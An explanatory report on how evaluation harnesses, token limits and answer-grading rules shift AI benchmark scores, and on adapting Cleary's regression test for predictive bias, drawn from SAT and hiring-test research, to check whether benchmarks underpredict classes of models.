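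Qwen3.8-27B collapsed in Goose partly because Goose has no tool for reading text files, so models have to use the command line, which most did. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, almost all of them attempts to read a file. It also tried to open text files with the image reader. But in a sample of 80 runs, it recovered from 40 of its 41 tool errors, so the bad calls cannot fully explain the collapse. In several tasks, Qwen worked out the right decisions but kept reasoning about details and never wrote the plan that the next step needed. On 26 tasks with images, it scored 50.9 in Goose, about its average across harnesses.

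Checking for crashed runs would miss some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally in Codex on ClawMark, a test of office work over several simulated days, yet scored only 12.0. In OpenCode it ended 88 percent of runs normally and scored 70.4. Kimi stated an intention to act but sent no tool call in 6.75 percent of the Codex runs and 40.5 percent of the runs in Pi, where it scored just as badly. Within each harness, though, those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this failure cannot be the main cause of the low scores.

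### Developers' own harnesses

An obvious remedy is to test each model in the harness its developer built for it. In February 2026 METR checked whether its general-purpose harnesses were holding models back. It had measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the harness carries one out. METR then repeated the measurements with the developers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

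Neither commercial harness gave a significant improvement. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. METR also read transcripts from tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It corrected those scores before making the comparison.

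Claude Code and Codex may have done no better, despite the engineering behind them, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's tasks have no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR thinks that prompts telling the agents not to give up early could moderately improve their results. Finding no significant difference between two harnesses for two models also doesn't rule out real differences of moderate size, and METR did not test whether the models' ranking changes with the harness.

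Later results also suggest that a developer's harness is not reliably the best one for its models. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two benchmarks but scored 7.9 points lower than OpenHands on the command-line tasks. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. As a class, the three OpenAI models in Yao and colleagues' study have an average residual of −1.8 points in Codex, or −0.8 without Qwen3.8-27B in the comparison. Both figures are too small to support a correction, and neither suggests that OpenAI's models have an advantage in OpenAI's own harness.

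### How answer formats change scores

On tests with short answers, the harness matters less than how the software finds and grades the answer. Many benchmarks let the model write freely and then search its text for a letter or number. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used three search rules to grade the same saved answers from one model to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the answer gave a score of 90.4 percent, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9 percent. A looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.6 percent, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

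A search rule is unfair to a class of models only if those models more often write answers in a form the rule misses. In *ABCD* (2026), the main rule for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, worked on more than 95 percent of most models' answers but on only about 70 to 80 percent of those from two DeepSeek models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives search-rule failure rates on the same test for many small open models, including 47.4 percent for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and 2.5 percent for a Falcon 3 model of the same size. A grader that counts unreadable answers as wrong would give the Llama model a much lower score regardless of its ability.

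Recent frontier models have the problem too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on linguistics puzzles with an automatic grader that compares answers with the key by position, so one missing or shifted line can make a whole row of correct answers count as wrong. The organizers wrote software to repair superficial faults, such as item labels the model had copied into its answers, and graded the same outputs again. Claude Opus rose from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, while models whose output was already clean kept the same score. The repair would have moved Claude Opus ahead of a model with clean output and a score of 70.

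Graders can also penalize long answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked for the answer on its own line, but its grader took the last option mentioned anywhere in the text. A model that gave the correct answer and then explained why the other options were wrong lost the point. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model that wrote shorter answers a false advantage of 29.8 points. Reasoning models that explain their answers at length could lose points in the same way, although this is an inference.

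Unreadable answers can also raise scores when a benchmark leaves them out of the total. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a benchmark that did this, which affected nine of ten models. When the auditors counted these answers and gave them the worst possible mark, the median score of the nine fell by 55.9 points. The audit also found a model that scored 0.3 percent when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.0 percent when only the beginning had to match.

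Some tests read the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter instead of searching its written answer. This works only if the model puts the letter where the software looks for it. Verma compared this method with ordinary written answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using a chat-style prompt. The two scores differed by 56.0 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model. These gaps vary too much for a single correction to work for all models, though one model per family is too few to establish what is typical of each family.

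Scores also depend on whether a question offers answer options. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU with the options than without them, though part of that gap may come from the grading, since a second model judged the open answers. A harness can change the format without the evaluator noticing. One harness in the study split each question among several copies of the model and usually failed to pass on the options. On a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this harness and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. These results concern safety behavior, not capability, but they show how an average over models can hide large effects in opposite directions.

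Whether a format error should count against a model depends on what the test is meant to predict. If customers feed the output into software that requires an exact format, the error will cause problems for them too, and repairing it before grading would make the prediction too high. If people will read the answers, a stray label hardly matters.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

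The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of harness, which would make the problem shrink with each generation. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76 over ten models, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). But the relationship disappeared when they counted only tasks completed in full (+0.16).

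Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive before collecting any data. The study, from June 2026, ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files. Each model attempted each question three times, with reasoning mode off. One harness was ReAct. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the last had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. These are the success rates on the harder questions among runs that finished without a technical error:

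| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace reports that the gap was largest for Opus, at 28 points, after excluding only the runs that hit one particular software fault. Opus is the strongest of the three Anthropic models, so Starace rejected the prediction that stronger models would have smaller gaps. On the easier questions, the gap did shrink as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

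Two problems weaken the rejection of the original prediction. First, ReAct had a full web browser instead of the other two harnesses' search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so the gap for Opus reflects both the tools and how the harness organizes the work. Second, the other two harnesses had identical tools, and comparing only those two supports the prediction fairly well. Between them, Haiku's scores differ by 27 points on the harder questions, Gemini's by 11, and the other three models' by less than 5.

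The other problem is that 348 of the 6,255 planned runs failed for technical reasons. All of them used Anthropic models, and all but three were in the two harnesses with the search tool. Most failed because Anthropic's web service returned an error code that the software could not handle. If every failed run counts as a wrong answer, the gap for Opus on the harder questions falls from 28 points to 14. The true gap is probably between the two, since failures may have been more common on questions that needed a lot of browsing.

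All three Anthropic models did much worse in ReAct than in the harness with a rater, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same in both and Gemini scored about 6 points higher in ReAct, a difference that could be chance. A test that used only this version of ReAct would probably underpredict Anthropic's models, including its strongest. For underprediction, it matters little whether the tools or the organization of the work caused the lower scores, because the tools are part of the harness.

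Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. A harness that doubles a model's odds of success raises a success rate of 50 percent to 67, but a rate of 95 percent only to 97, and a rate of 5 percent only to about 10. Strong models' scores should therefore vary little between harnesses on easy tasks and more on hard ones. The results from Li and colleagues fit this pattern. On the hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 varied by 27 points across the four general-purpose harnesses, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved almost nothing, varied by 6. On the easier TUA-Bench, Claude varied by 7 points and DeepSeek by 11. This explanation is an inference, and it does not account for breakdowns like Qwen3.8-27B's in Goose.

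### Whether rankings hold

However, a study by Ndzomga, cited by Starace, found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models largely intact. The study covered 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. This is compatible with the reversals, because the models that change places are mostly similar in strength. On Li and colleagues' command-line tasks, Kimi K3 came fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifth in all four general-purpose harnesses, while the top three changed order. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses that Yao and colleagues tested. Among the closely matched models behind it, GLM-5.3-Flash ranged from eighth place in Codex to first in Nanobot.

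A buyer choosing between two leading models should therefore not trust a ranking from a single harness. Even a ranking that is stable across harnesses is no evidence that the scores are right. Qwen3.8-27B placed between eighth and tenth in every harness, while its score ranged from 25.9 to 65.1.

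## Comparing regression lines between classes

A tight token cap or an awkward harness is reason to suspect that a class of models scores too low. To find out whether the scores underpredict the models' later performance, an evaluator has to compare the two. Educational testers have a standard method for this, which dates back to a 1966 study of Black and white students at three American colleges.

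### Cleary's definition of test bias

In the early 1960s, some evidence suggested that admissions tests underrated Black students. Clark and Plotkin (1963) studied Black students who had applied to a scholarship fund to attend integrated colleges, and reported that these students did far better than their test scores indicated. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) thought the finding deserved further investigation but noted several weaknesses. Clark and Plotkin had incomplete records for part of their sample. They also weighted grades from all colleges equally, although some colleges were much more selective than others.

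Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased for a group if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup" when predicting the intended outcome. A test is therefore biased if the common line regularly underpredicts or overpredicts the group, though Cleary remarked that the word "biased" suggests unfairness mainly when the prediction is too low.

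The data were hard to get. College administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some colleges had too few for an analysis. Most colleges kept no record of race, so at two of them a pair of examiners used the identification photographs in student files to identify students' race. Cleary also drew a sample of white students who matched the Black students in curriculum, because a difference in courses could be mistaken for a difference in the test.

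At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, but Black students earned lower grades than the common line predicted, so the error was in their favor. Cleary drew no general conclusion from these three colleges.

The journal version, *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1968), became the usual reference for the method. Meade and Tonidandel (2015) write in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary* that the profession has since made it a central way to check tests for bias, despite numerous shortcomings. In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper (2024) quote the current American standards for educational tests and for hiring tests, both of which involve looking for differences in the slope or intercept of the regression lines.

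Under this definition, a low average score is not bias if the class does correspondingly badly in deployment. Newsom (2025) makes the same point about people in teaching slides on psychological measurement, noting that a gap between group averages does not show that a test is biased, even if it persists over many years. A test can also be biased when two classes have identical average scores, if one of them does much better in deployment than the line predicts.

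A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not whether two groups follow the same line. In the SAT study by Marini and colleagues, the two halves of the test together correlated more strongly with first-year grades for women (0.56) than for men (0.51). The test was therefore slightly better at distinguishing stronger from weaker students among women than among men, yet its predictions for women were too low on average.

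### The equation and the order of the tests

To compare the lines, an analyst fits one equation to all the data:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

Here Y is the criterion, X is the test score, and G is 0 for models in a reference class and 1 for models in the class under study. For the reference class, the last two terms are zero, so the line is Y = b₀ + b₁X. For the other class, it is Y = (b₀ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₃)X.

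The coefficient b₀ is the predicted outcome for a reference-class model with a score of zero, and b₁ is how much the prediction rises with each extra point. The coefficient b₂ is the difference between the two classes' intercepts, which is the vertical distance between their lines at a score of zero, and b₃ is the difference between their slopes. At a score of X, the lines are b₂ + b₃X apart. Since few models score zero, analysts often subtract the average score from X, which makes b₂ the distance between the lines at the average score.

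The tests compare three versions of the equation. The common line uses only b₀ and b₁. Adding b₂ allows parallel lines at different heights, and adding b₃ as well lets each class have its own slope. A fuller version always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. The usual statistic is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − p)]

where RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared prediction errors for the simpler and the fuller version, q is the number of coefficients the fuller version adds, n is the number of models tested, and p is the number of coefficients in the fuller version.

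The analyst first compares the common line with the full equation, which tests b₂ and b₃ together for any difference between the classes. If the test detects none, the analyst keeps the common line and stops. Starting with a joint test leaves fewer chances to find a difference by luck.

If the joint test shows a difference, the analyst tests the slopes by comparing the parallel lines with the full equation. When the slopes differ, no single number describes the bias. For example, with b₂ = −15 and b₃ = 0.3, the lines cross at a score of 50. Models in the class under study do worse than reference models with the same score when that score is below 50, and better when it is above 50. If the slopes do not differ clearly, the analyst tests the intercepts by comparing the common line with the parallel lines.

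Aguinis and Culpepper recommend choosing the version of the equation that would best predict new data. To find it, they use the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly an equation fits and adds a penalty of 2 for each estimated quantity. They choose the version with the lowest total. In their simulations, this was usually the same version that a direct check on fresh data would pick. The method may appeal to an evaluator with few models, because all of them can be used to fit the equation and none have to be held back for checking.

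### A worked example with two classes of models

Suppose an evaluator has two classes of equal size. Class A follows the line Y = 10 + 0.8X and has an average score of 60. Class B follows Y = 22 + 0.8X and has an average score of 50. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 within each class. With class A as the reference, b₂ is 12 and b₃ is zero, so a class B model does 12 points better in deployment than a class A model with the same score.

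The average outcome is 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58 for class A and 22 + 0.8 × 50 = 62 for class B, so class B has a higher average outcome despite its lower average score.

The slope of the common line is the covariance of scores and outcomes divided by the variance of scores. Within each class the covariance is 0.8 × 100 = 80. Across all models the average score is 55 and the average outcome is 60, so class A is 5 points above average in score and 2 below in outcome, while class B is the opposite. This adds −10 to the covariance and 25 to the variance. The slope is therefore 70 / 125 = 0.56. The line has to pass through the overall averages, so its intercept is 60 − 0.56 × 55 = 29.2, and the common line is

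Y = 29.2 + 0.56X

At class B's average score of 50, the line predicts 57.2, but the class averages 62. The test underpredicts class B by 4.8 points on average and overpredicts class A by the same amount. The error also changes with the score:

| Score | Common line | Class A's actual average | Class B's actual average | Underprediction of class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51.6 | 42 | 54 | 2.4 |
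| 50 | 57.2 | 50 | 62 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 62.8 | 58 | 70 | 7.2 |
| 70 | 68.4 | 66 | 78 | 9.6 |

The underprediction grows with the score because the common line is flatter than either class's own line. Class B models cluster at low scores and do well for those scores, which pulls up the left end of the line, while class A pulls down the right end. The strongest class B models are therefore underpredicted the most, and an evaluator who looks only at the average error of 4.8 points would miss this.

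That average also makes the difference between the classes look smaller than it is. The classes lie an average of 4.8 points from the common line in opposite directions, a total of 9.6, but models from different classes with the same score differ by 12 points. The total is smaller because some of the difference between the classes changes the slope of the common line. If the two classes had the same average score, the common line would run exactly midway between their separate lines, 6 points from each.

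The errors also depend on the relative sizes of the classes. If class B made up only a quarter of the models, the line would lie closer to class A's, underpredicting class B by 7.6 points on average and overpredicting class A by only 2.5. A small or new class can therefore have a large error with little effect on the fit for the other models.

A fault in the test could produce these lines. Suppose both classes would follow class A's line under good conditions, but the harness takes 15 points off every class B score. Each class B model then does as well as a class A model that scores 15 points higher, which raises class B's line by 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. If the test instead took a fifth off every class B score, so that stronger models lost more points, class B's line would have the same intercept as class A's but a slope of 1.0. A token cap that mainly hurts strong models might produce a steeper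 line like this. These links between faults and coefficients are inferred from the algebra, and the regression cannot confirm the cause. Class B's line would also be higher if its customers brought easier jobs.

### The SAT and women's grades

The best-documented case in people is the SAT, which underpredicts women's college grades. When Marini and colleagues predicted grades from both sections of the test, women's grades were on average 0.12 points higher than predicted and men's were 0.16 points lower. They fitted a separate regression at each college and then averaged the errors for each group, so they didn't have to treat grades from different colleges as equal.

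Published figures for this effect vary partly because some compare women with the common line and others with men. In this sample, where grades had a standard deviation of 0.81 points, women's grades were about 0.15 standard deviations above the common line, but the gap between women and men was 0.28 points, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *An investigation of ethnic and gender intercept bias in the SAT's prediction*, a study of just over 900 students at one large university, puts the typical gap between women and men in earlier research at about 0.2 standard deviations.

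Colleges rarely use the SAT alone, and adding high-school grades makes the underprediction smaller. Marini and colleagues found that, with both predictors, women did 0.09 points better than predicted and men 0.11 points worse, which reduces the gap to 0.20 points. *Once Upon a Time in the Test*, a meta-analysis, also found that high-school grades reduce the underprediction without eliminating it. It found no underprediction for graduate admissions tests.

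High-school grades alone leave an even smaller gap between women and men, 0.14 points. Adding the SAT widens the gap to 0.20 but makes the prediction more accurate overall. The correlation with college grades rises from 0.53 to 0.61, after a correction for the limited range of scores among admitted students. Adding a second benchmark to an AI evaluation could likewise improve predictions overall while making them less even between classes of models, though this is an inference.

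Marini and colleagues consider these errors minor. They use a convention in which a difference must reach 0.2 standard deviations to count as even small, and with both predictors, only one of the many groups they examined did so, a group of 319 students. But they compare each group with a common regression line fitted partly to that group's own data, and women were 57 percent of the sample. The gap between women and men is about a quarter of a standard deviation even with high-school grades included, which would pass the threshold.

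The largest comparison of women and men at equal scores is *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016), a reanalysis of College Board data on about 478,000 students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. Women earned 0.15 grade points more than men with the same SAT scores and high-school grades. That is again close to 0.2 standard deviations, if grades varied as much as in the later sample. Reading and mathematics scores were also more strongly related to grades for women, so the slopes differed as well as the intercepts.

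The differences between groups vary considerably from college to college. When Aguinis and colleagues compared men with women, and Black and Hispanic students with white students, the two groups' predicted grades differed by as much as 0.25 points at many colleges, and not always in the same direction. Sample size, the range of scores and the other technical factors they checked did not account for all of this variation. A correction that is right for the average college could therefore be wrong for a particular one. Similarly, underprediction of AI models measured at one company might not hold at another.

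Besides differences in courses and grading, an artefact of the method may account for some of the apparent effect.

### Grades that the tests predicted too high

Critics of admissions tests expected them to underpredict Black students' grades. *Test Bias* (Temp, 1971) compared regressions at 13 integrated colleges, with particular attention to whether a formula suited to white students would do this. Most studies since have found that such formulas predict Black students' grades too high. Aguinis and colleagues found that Black students earned on average 0.19 grade points less, and Hispanic students 0.10 points less, than white students with the same scores and high-school grades.

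High-school grades predicted college grades more evenly across women and men than the SAT did, but they overpredicted more for Black students. In the sample from Marini and colleagues, high-school grades alone overpredicted Black students' college grades by 0.18 points, and the SAT alone by 0.13. Using both reduced the error to 0.10.

The direction of the error can depend on which part of a test an analyst uses. Among the 3,458 students whose best language was not English, the reading and writing half of the SAT underpredicted grades by 0.13 points, while the mathematics half overpredicted them by 0.11. Together, the two halves underpredicted grades by only 0.03 points. Underprediction therefore depends on the combination of test, outcome and group. A coding benchmark might underpredict a class of models that a mathematics benchmark overpredicts.

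Researchers have not even agreed on whether hiring tests underpredict or overpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a 2020 meta-analysis of 305 samples, which concluded that cognitive ability tests underpredict their performance in many conditions. In 2023, two of its critics and one of its own authors reached the opposite conclusion from 119 other studies. The dispute is largely about how to correct for the fact that employers had already selected the workers in the data.

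Overprediction does not show that a test is harmless. Aguinis and colleagues list possible explanations for it, including anxiety about confirming a stereotype and differences between groups in mentoring and course difficulty. But a plausible reason for a test to underrate a class of models does not establish that it does. Critics of the SAT had plausible reasons to think it underrated some groups, but regressions usually showed that it overpredicted their performance.

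### What an AI evaluator would need

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published this analysis for AI models, which would regress a deployment outcome on a capability score and compare the lines between model classes. Checking benchmarks against later performance is already a familiar idea in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, includes predictive validity among its criteria for judging a test. Several recent studies come close to the full analysis, but each lacks one part of it.

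*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of the questions. In one experiment, the researchers left a model family out when fitting the equation, then predicted that family's scores. Almost every method was slightly less accurate than it was for models from familiar families. This is similar to Cleary's question, but the outcome is still a test score, and the error measures show the size of the errors but not whether the predictions were too low or too high.

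*OWE-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long engineering tasks and compares their scores on hidden cases with their scores on cases they can see while working. Gemini 4 Argon's visible score was 35 points above its hidden score, about twice the median gap for the other 13 models. A line fitted to all the models to predict hidden scores from visible ones would account for much of the typical gap but overpredict Argon's hidden score. Argon would rank fifth instead of eighth if the benchmark counted only visible cases. Hidden cases are a stricter test than visible ones, but they still don't measure performance in deployment.

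Two other studies use benchmark data alone. *One Capability or Many* (2026) leaves out one benchmark at a time and predicts it from the rest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) checks whether models of equal estimated ability but different developers have the same chance of passing each item in HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough models for a stable comparison.

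For the full analysis, an evaluator would first need a score for every model from the same test, under recorded conditions, and an outcome from the same version of the model in use. The outcome cannot be another test score because, as *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) explains, a benchmark result is evidence only for the response it records, and a decision to deploy may depend on a different response. For instance, a model may write correct code in a test but leave customers with code they cannot maintain.

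The outcomes must also be comparable between classes. If one class gets harder jobs, its line will be lower for reasons unrelated to the test, just as grades from a selective college mean something different from grades elsewhere. A company that uses many models could avoid this by assigning jobs to them at random. Otherwise, the evaluator could follow Marini and colleagues and fit a separate regression for each customer or type of work, as long as each has models from both classes.

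The evaluator should choose the classes before looking at the results. Models can be grouped in many ways, such as by developer, release date, size or reasoning style, and with enough groupings some class will seem underpredicted by chance. The classes' scores also have to overlap. If every new model scores above every old one, no old and new models have equal scores to compare, and the result depends on assuming that each line continues straight beyond its own data.

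Having enough models is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If outcomes in the worked example scatter around each class's line with a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator would need about 15 models per class for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 12-point gap at the 5 percent significance level. But that gap is large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations of the outcome. The evaluator would need about 290 models per class to detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the size often given for women's grades. Qwen, the largest family in the experiment on left-out families, had 59 models. Running more jobs on the same models makes each outcome more precise but does not increase the number of models.

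## When an apparent underprediction is a statistical artefact

A class of models can perform better than the common regression line predicts even if the test treats every class alike. A noisy test, a missing predictor or a selective sample can produce this result, including when the evaluator has gathered enough models. Meade and Tonidandel warn that a difference between regression lines is not enough to show that something is wrong with a test, and that removing the difference is sometimes impossible or undesirable. Their field studies students and employees, so applying its results to AI models is an inference throughout this section.

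### How noise makes the stronger class look underpredicted

Every test score is partly luck. A model may stumble on a task it usually solves, or the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it. Let T be a model's true score, the average it would get over endless repeats with fresh tasks, and let E be the luck in one result, so that the observed score is X = T + E. Now suppose that a single line connects true scores to deployment outcomes for every model, whatever its class:

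Y = a + bT + e

Here e stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Within a class, luck adds to the variance of the observed scores but not to their covariance with the outcomes. The slope of Y on X within the class is therefore br rather than b. The factor r is the reliability within the class, which is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models.

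The flatter line still passes through the class's average score μ and its average outcome a + bμ, so its intercept is a + bμ − brμ, or a + b(1 − r)μ. For two classes with the same reliability but different average scores, the intercepts differ by

b(1 − r)(μ₁ − μ₂)

although the true line is the same for both. With b = 0.8, r = 0.75 and averages of 70 and 50, the false difference is 0.8 × 0.25 × 20 = 4 points, and the stronger class has the higher line.

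Suppose two models both score 60, one from a class that averages 70 and the other from a class that averages 50. The first model probably scored below its class average partly through bad luck, so the best estimate of its true score is 62.5. The second probably scored above its class average partly through good luck, so the best estimate of its true score is 57.5. The 5-point difference between these estimates becomes a 4-point difference in deployment.

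Linn and Werts (1971), in *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement*, warned that ignoring measurement error when adjusting for group differences can lead to wrong conclusions. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, calculated how often this happens with a typical hiring test. They assumed a reliability of 0.80, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' averages, and no true difference between the groups' regression lines. With 250 people, the analysis would still find a significant intercept difference 11.7 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 1,500 people, the rate rises to 45.8 percent. A larger sample makes the mistake more likely because the false gap stays the same size while the uncertainty around it shrinks.

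Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, draw a stronger conclusion from Millsap's earlier proofs. If a test measures ability in the same way in two groups that differ in ability, their regression lines must differ except in a few unusual cases. Such a test will therefore usually fail Cleary's regression test, even though it measures both groups fairly. Adding items that are biased against the lower-scoring group can make it pass, but this makes the test less fair.

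In the example, an evaluator could make the two lines coincide by adding 6.7 points to every score in the stronger class, since 6.7 × 0.6 is about 4. The new scores would predict deployment better, because a model's class helps predict how lucky its score was, but they would overstate the class's true scores by 6.7 points. The test therefore does underpredict the stronger class, but this is not evidence of an elicitation gap.

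Evaluators can easily make this mistake with AI models. Newer models usually score higher than older ones, so a noisy benchmark will make them look underpredicted even if its token budget is ample. A token cap that cuts newer models off too early would shift the result in the same direction, so an evaluator who expects that problem may mistake the noise for evidence of it.

Reliability also depends on how much the models in a class differ. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of 5 points. In a class whose observed scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 1 − 25/100, or 0.75. In a more closely matched class, with a standard deviation of 7, it is only about 0.49. Across all models together, with a standard deviation of 20, it is 0.94. An evaluator who used 0.94 for the first class would expect a false gap of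 1 point instead of 4.

If the test's reliability differs between classes, the observed slopes will differ too, as Aguinis and Culpepper show. With a true slope of 0.8 in both classes, the observed slope is 0.72 for a class with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.48 for a class with a reliability of 0.6. A harness that crashes at random for one class could reduce that class's observed slope in this way.

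Noise cannot explain every underprediction. Women score lower than men on the SAT, so noise in the test should make the common line overpredict their grades, but the line underpredicts them. The underpredicted class B in the earlier worked example also had the lower average score. If reliability were 0.75 in both classes, correcting for noise would widen the gap between them from 12 points to about 14.7.

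### Predictors that the regression leaves out

Deployment performance depends on more than any one test measures. A coding benchmark with complete instructions, for example, does not test whether a model asks for missing information, though customers' instructions are often incomplete. Suppose that each point of skill at asking, Z, adds c points to the outcome. A regression without Z will then show a gap between the classes of

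c × (the difference in Z between models of the two classes with the same score)

If c is 0.5 and one class is 12 points better at asking, that class will look underpredicted by 6 points relative to the other. Adding a test of asking would close the gap, but a larger token budget would not, because nothing lowered the class's coding scores. If the class were worse at asking, leaving out that test would make it look overpredicted.

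The missing variable can also describe the customers. Aguinis and Culpepper give examples from colleges, such as how demanding students' courses are and how much advising they receive. For AI models, the equivalents might be how difficult the jobs are and how skilled the customers are. These influences can change slopes as well as intercepts. When they correlate with true scores, the slope within a class becomes br + ν, where ν is the covariance between the true scores and the omitted influences, divided by the variance of the observed scores. If one developer's strongest models go mainly to its most skilled customers, that developer's line will be steeper than the test alone would make it.

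The underprediction for women is partly an artefact of this kind, since adding high-school grades to the SAT narrows the gap. Dahlke and Sackett (2021) argue in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* that an institution that combines several predictors should test the combination for bias as well as each predictor. Likewise, an evaluator who makes decisions from an average of five benchmarks should check that average for bias.

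However, adding predictors can introduce new bias. The formula for the false gap assumes a single noisy predictor. With several, the errors can bias the coefficients by unpredictable amounts and in unpredictable directions, as Patteson and Wolfle (1981) found in a study of educational attainment, *Specification Bias in Causal Models with Fallible Indicators*. For example, adding a second benchmark with only 20 tasks might remove one false gap but create another.

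### When only released models have outcomes

Evaluators have deployment outcomes only for the models that developers released, just as colleges have grades only for the students they admitted. Testing specialists call this range restriction because the selected group usually has a narrower range of scores than the full group.

Aguinis and colleagues explain in their 2016 study of college admissions that selection does not bias the lines' coefficients if the relationship is linear and selection depends only on the recorded scores. A developer that released every model scoring above 60, and no others, would meet the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, the usual estimates of uncertainty need correcting.

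Real developers also know things the evaluator does not. Suppose models with a score of 50 would average 40 in deployment, whatever their class. One developer releases all of its models, and those with a score of 50 average 40. Another first tries its models with a few private customers and releases only the better half of those that score 50, which average 48. The second developer's class looks underpredicted by 8 points relative to the first, though the test is not biased against it. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to know how each developer decides what to release. Aguinis and colleagues could not check the corresponding assumption for colleges without more information from admissions offices.

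Selection can also make a difference in slope look like a difference in intercept. Suppose one class follows Y = 10 + 0.6X and another follows Y = 10 + 0.8X. At a score of 20 the second class does 4 points better, and at a score of 80 it does 16 points better. If developers release only models with scores from 70 to 80, the evaluator sees only gaps of 14 to 16 points, so the lines look parallel and about 15 points apart. A correction based on those lines would be far too large for a weak model.

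In the 2010 simulation by Aguinis and colleagues, the analysis produced a false intercept difference about 7 percent of the time when the slopes were equal and 82 percent of the time when a slope difference accounted for 4 percent of the variance in outcomes. These rates are for samples of 1,000 and a reliability of 0.90, with only the top 40 percent of scorers included.

Testing models only after they are on the market does not solve the problem, because selection has already shaped that group. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes a similar assumption about hiring, that range restriction is no concern in studies that test people already in the job, who have also been selected.

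### Slope differences that small samples miss

Statistical power, the chance that an analysis will detect a real difference, is much lower for slopes than for intercepts. All the models near the middle of the range help to estimate a line's height, but the estimate of its slope depends heavily on the few models at the ends.

At the sample sizes an AI evaluator might have, a difference in slopes is much harder to detect than a difference in intercepts. In the earlier worked example, scores and prediction errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 15 models per class give an 80 percent chance of detecting the intercept difference. With the same models, the chance of detecting a difference between slopes of 0.8 and 1.0 is only about 8 percent, barely above the 5 percent rate of false alarms. Raising it to 80 percent would take about 390 models per class. A token cap might produce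 this kind of slope difference.

Studies of hiring tests have had the same problem. According to reviews cited by Aguinis and colleagues, these studies typically have samples of around 100 people. Even large samples can have low power if one group is small or the test barely predicts performance. One study of a government aptitude test compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers. The correlation between test scores and performance was 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues estimate that the study had a 10 percent chance of detecting a slope difference of the size it observed.

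For a given total number of models, a comparison has less power when the class sizes are unequal, because power depends on their harmonic mean. Comparing 50 models with 5 gives about as much power as comparing 9 with 9.

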